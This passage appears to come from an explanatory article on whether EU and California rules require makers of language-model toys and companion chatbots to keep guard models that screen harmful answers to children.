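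Toys will face somewhat stricter rules. The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation, which applies from August 2030, requires makers to consider risks to children's mental health when they assess a digital toy. A guard that screens the model's answers would be an obvious way to reduce such risks in a talking toy with a language model. But a maker could argue that it had trained the model well enough not to need a guard, and an assessor would need good tests to dispute this.

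A California law comes closer to requiring a check on a model's output. Since January 2026, companies that operate companion chatbots there have had to maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law exempts simple voice assistants, but it could cover a toy that builds a relationship with a child over many conversations. It leaves open whether the protocol must include a guard model.

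Makers can still choose to add guards and explain how they work, as Apple does for the language model on its phones. These explanations help app developers decide whether to add another check, but a maker can change them more easily than a carmaker can change a car's type approval. If a toymaker dropped a 60 MB guard so it could use a cheaper memory chip, none of these laws would require it to restore that particular guard. Parents might not notice until the toy gave their child a harmful answer.
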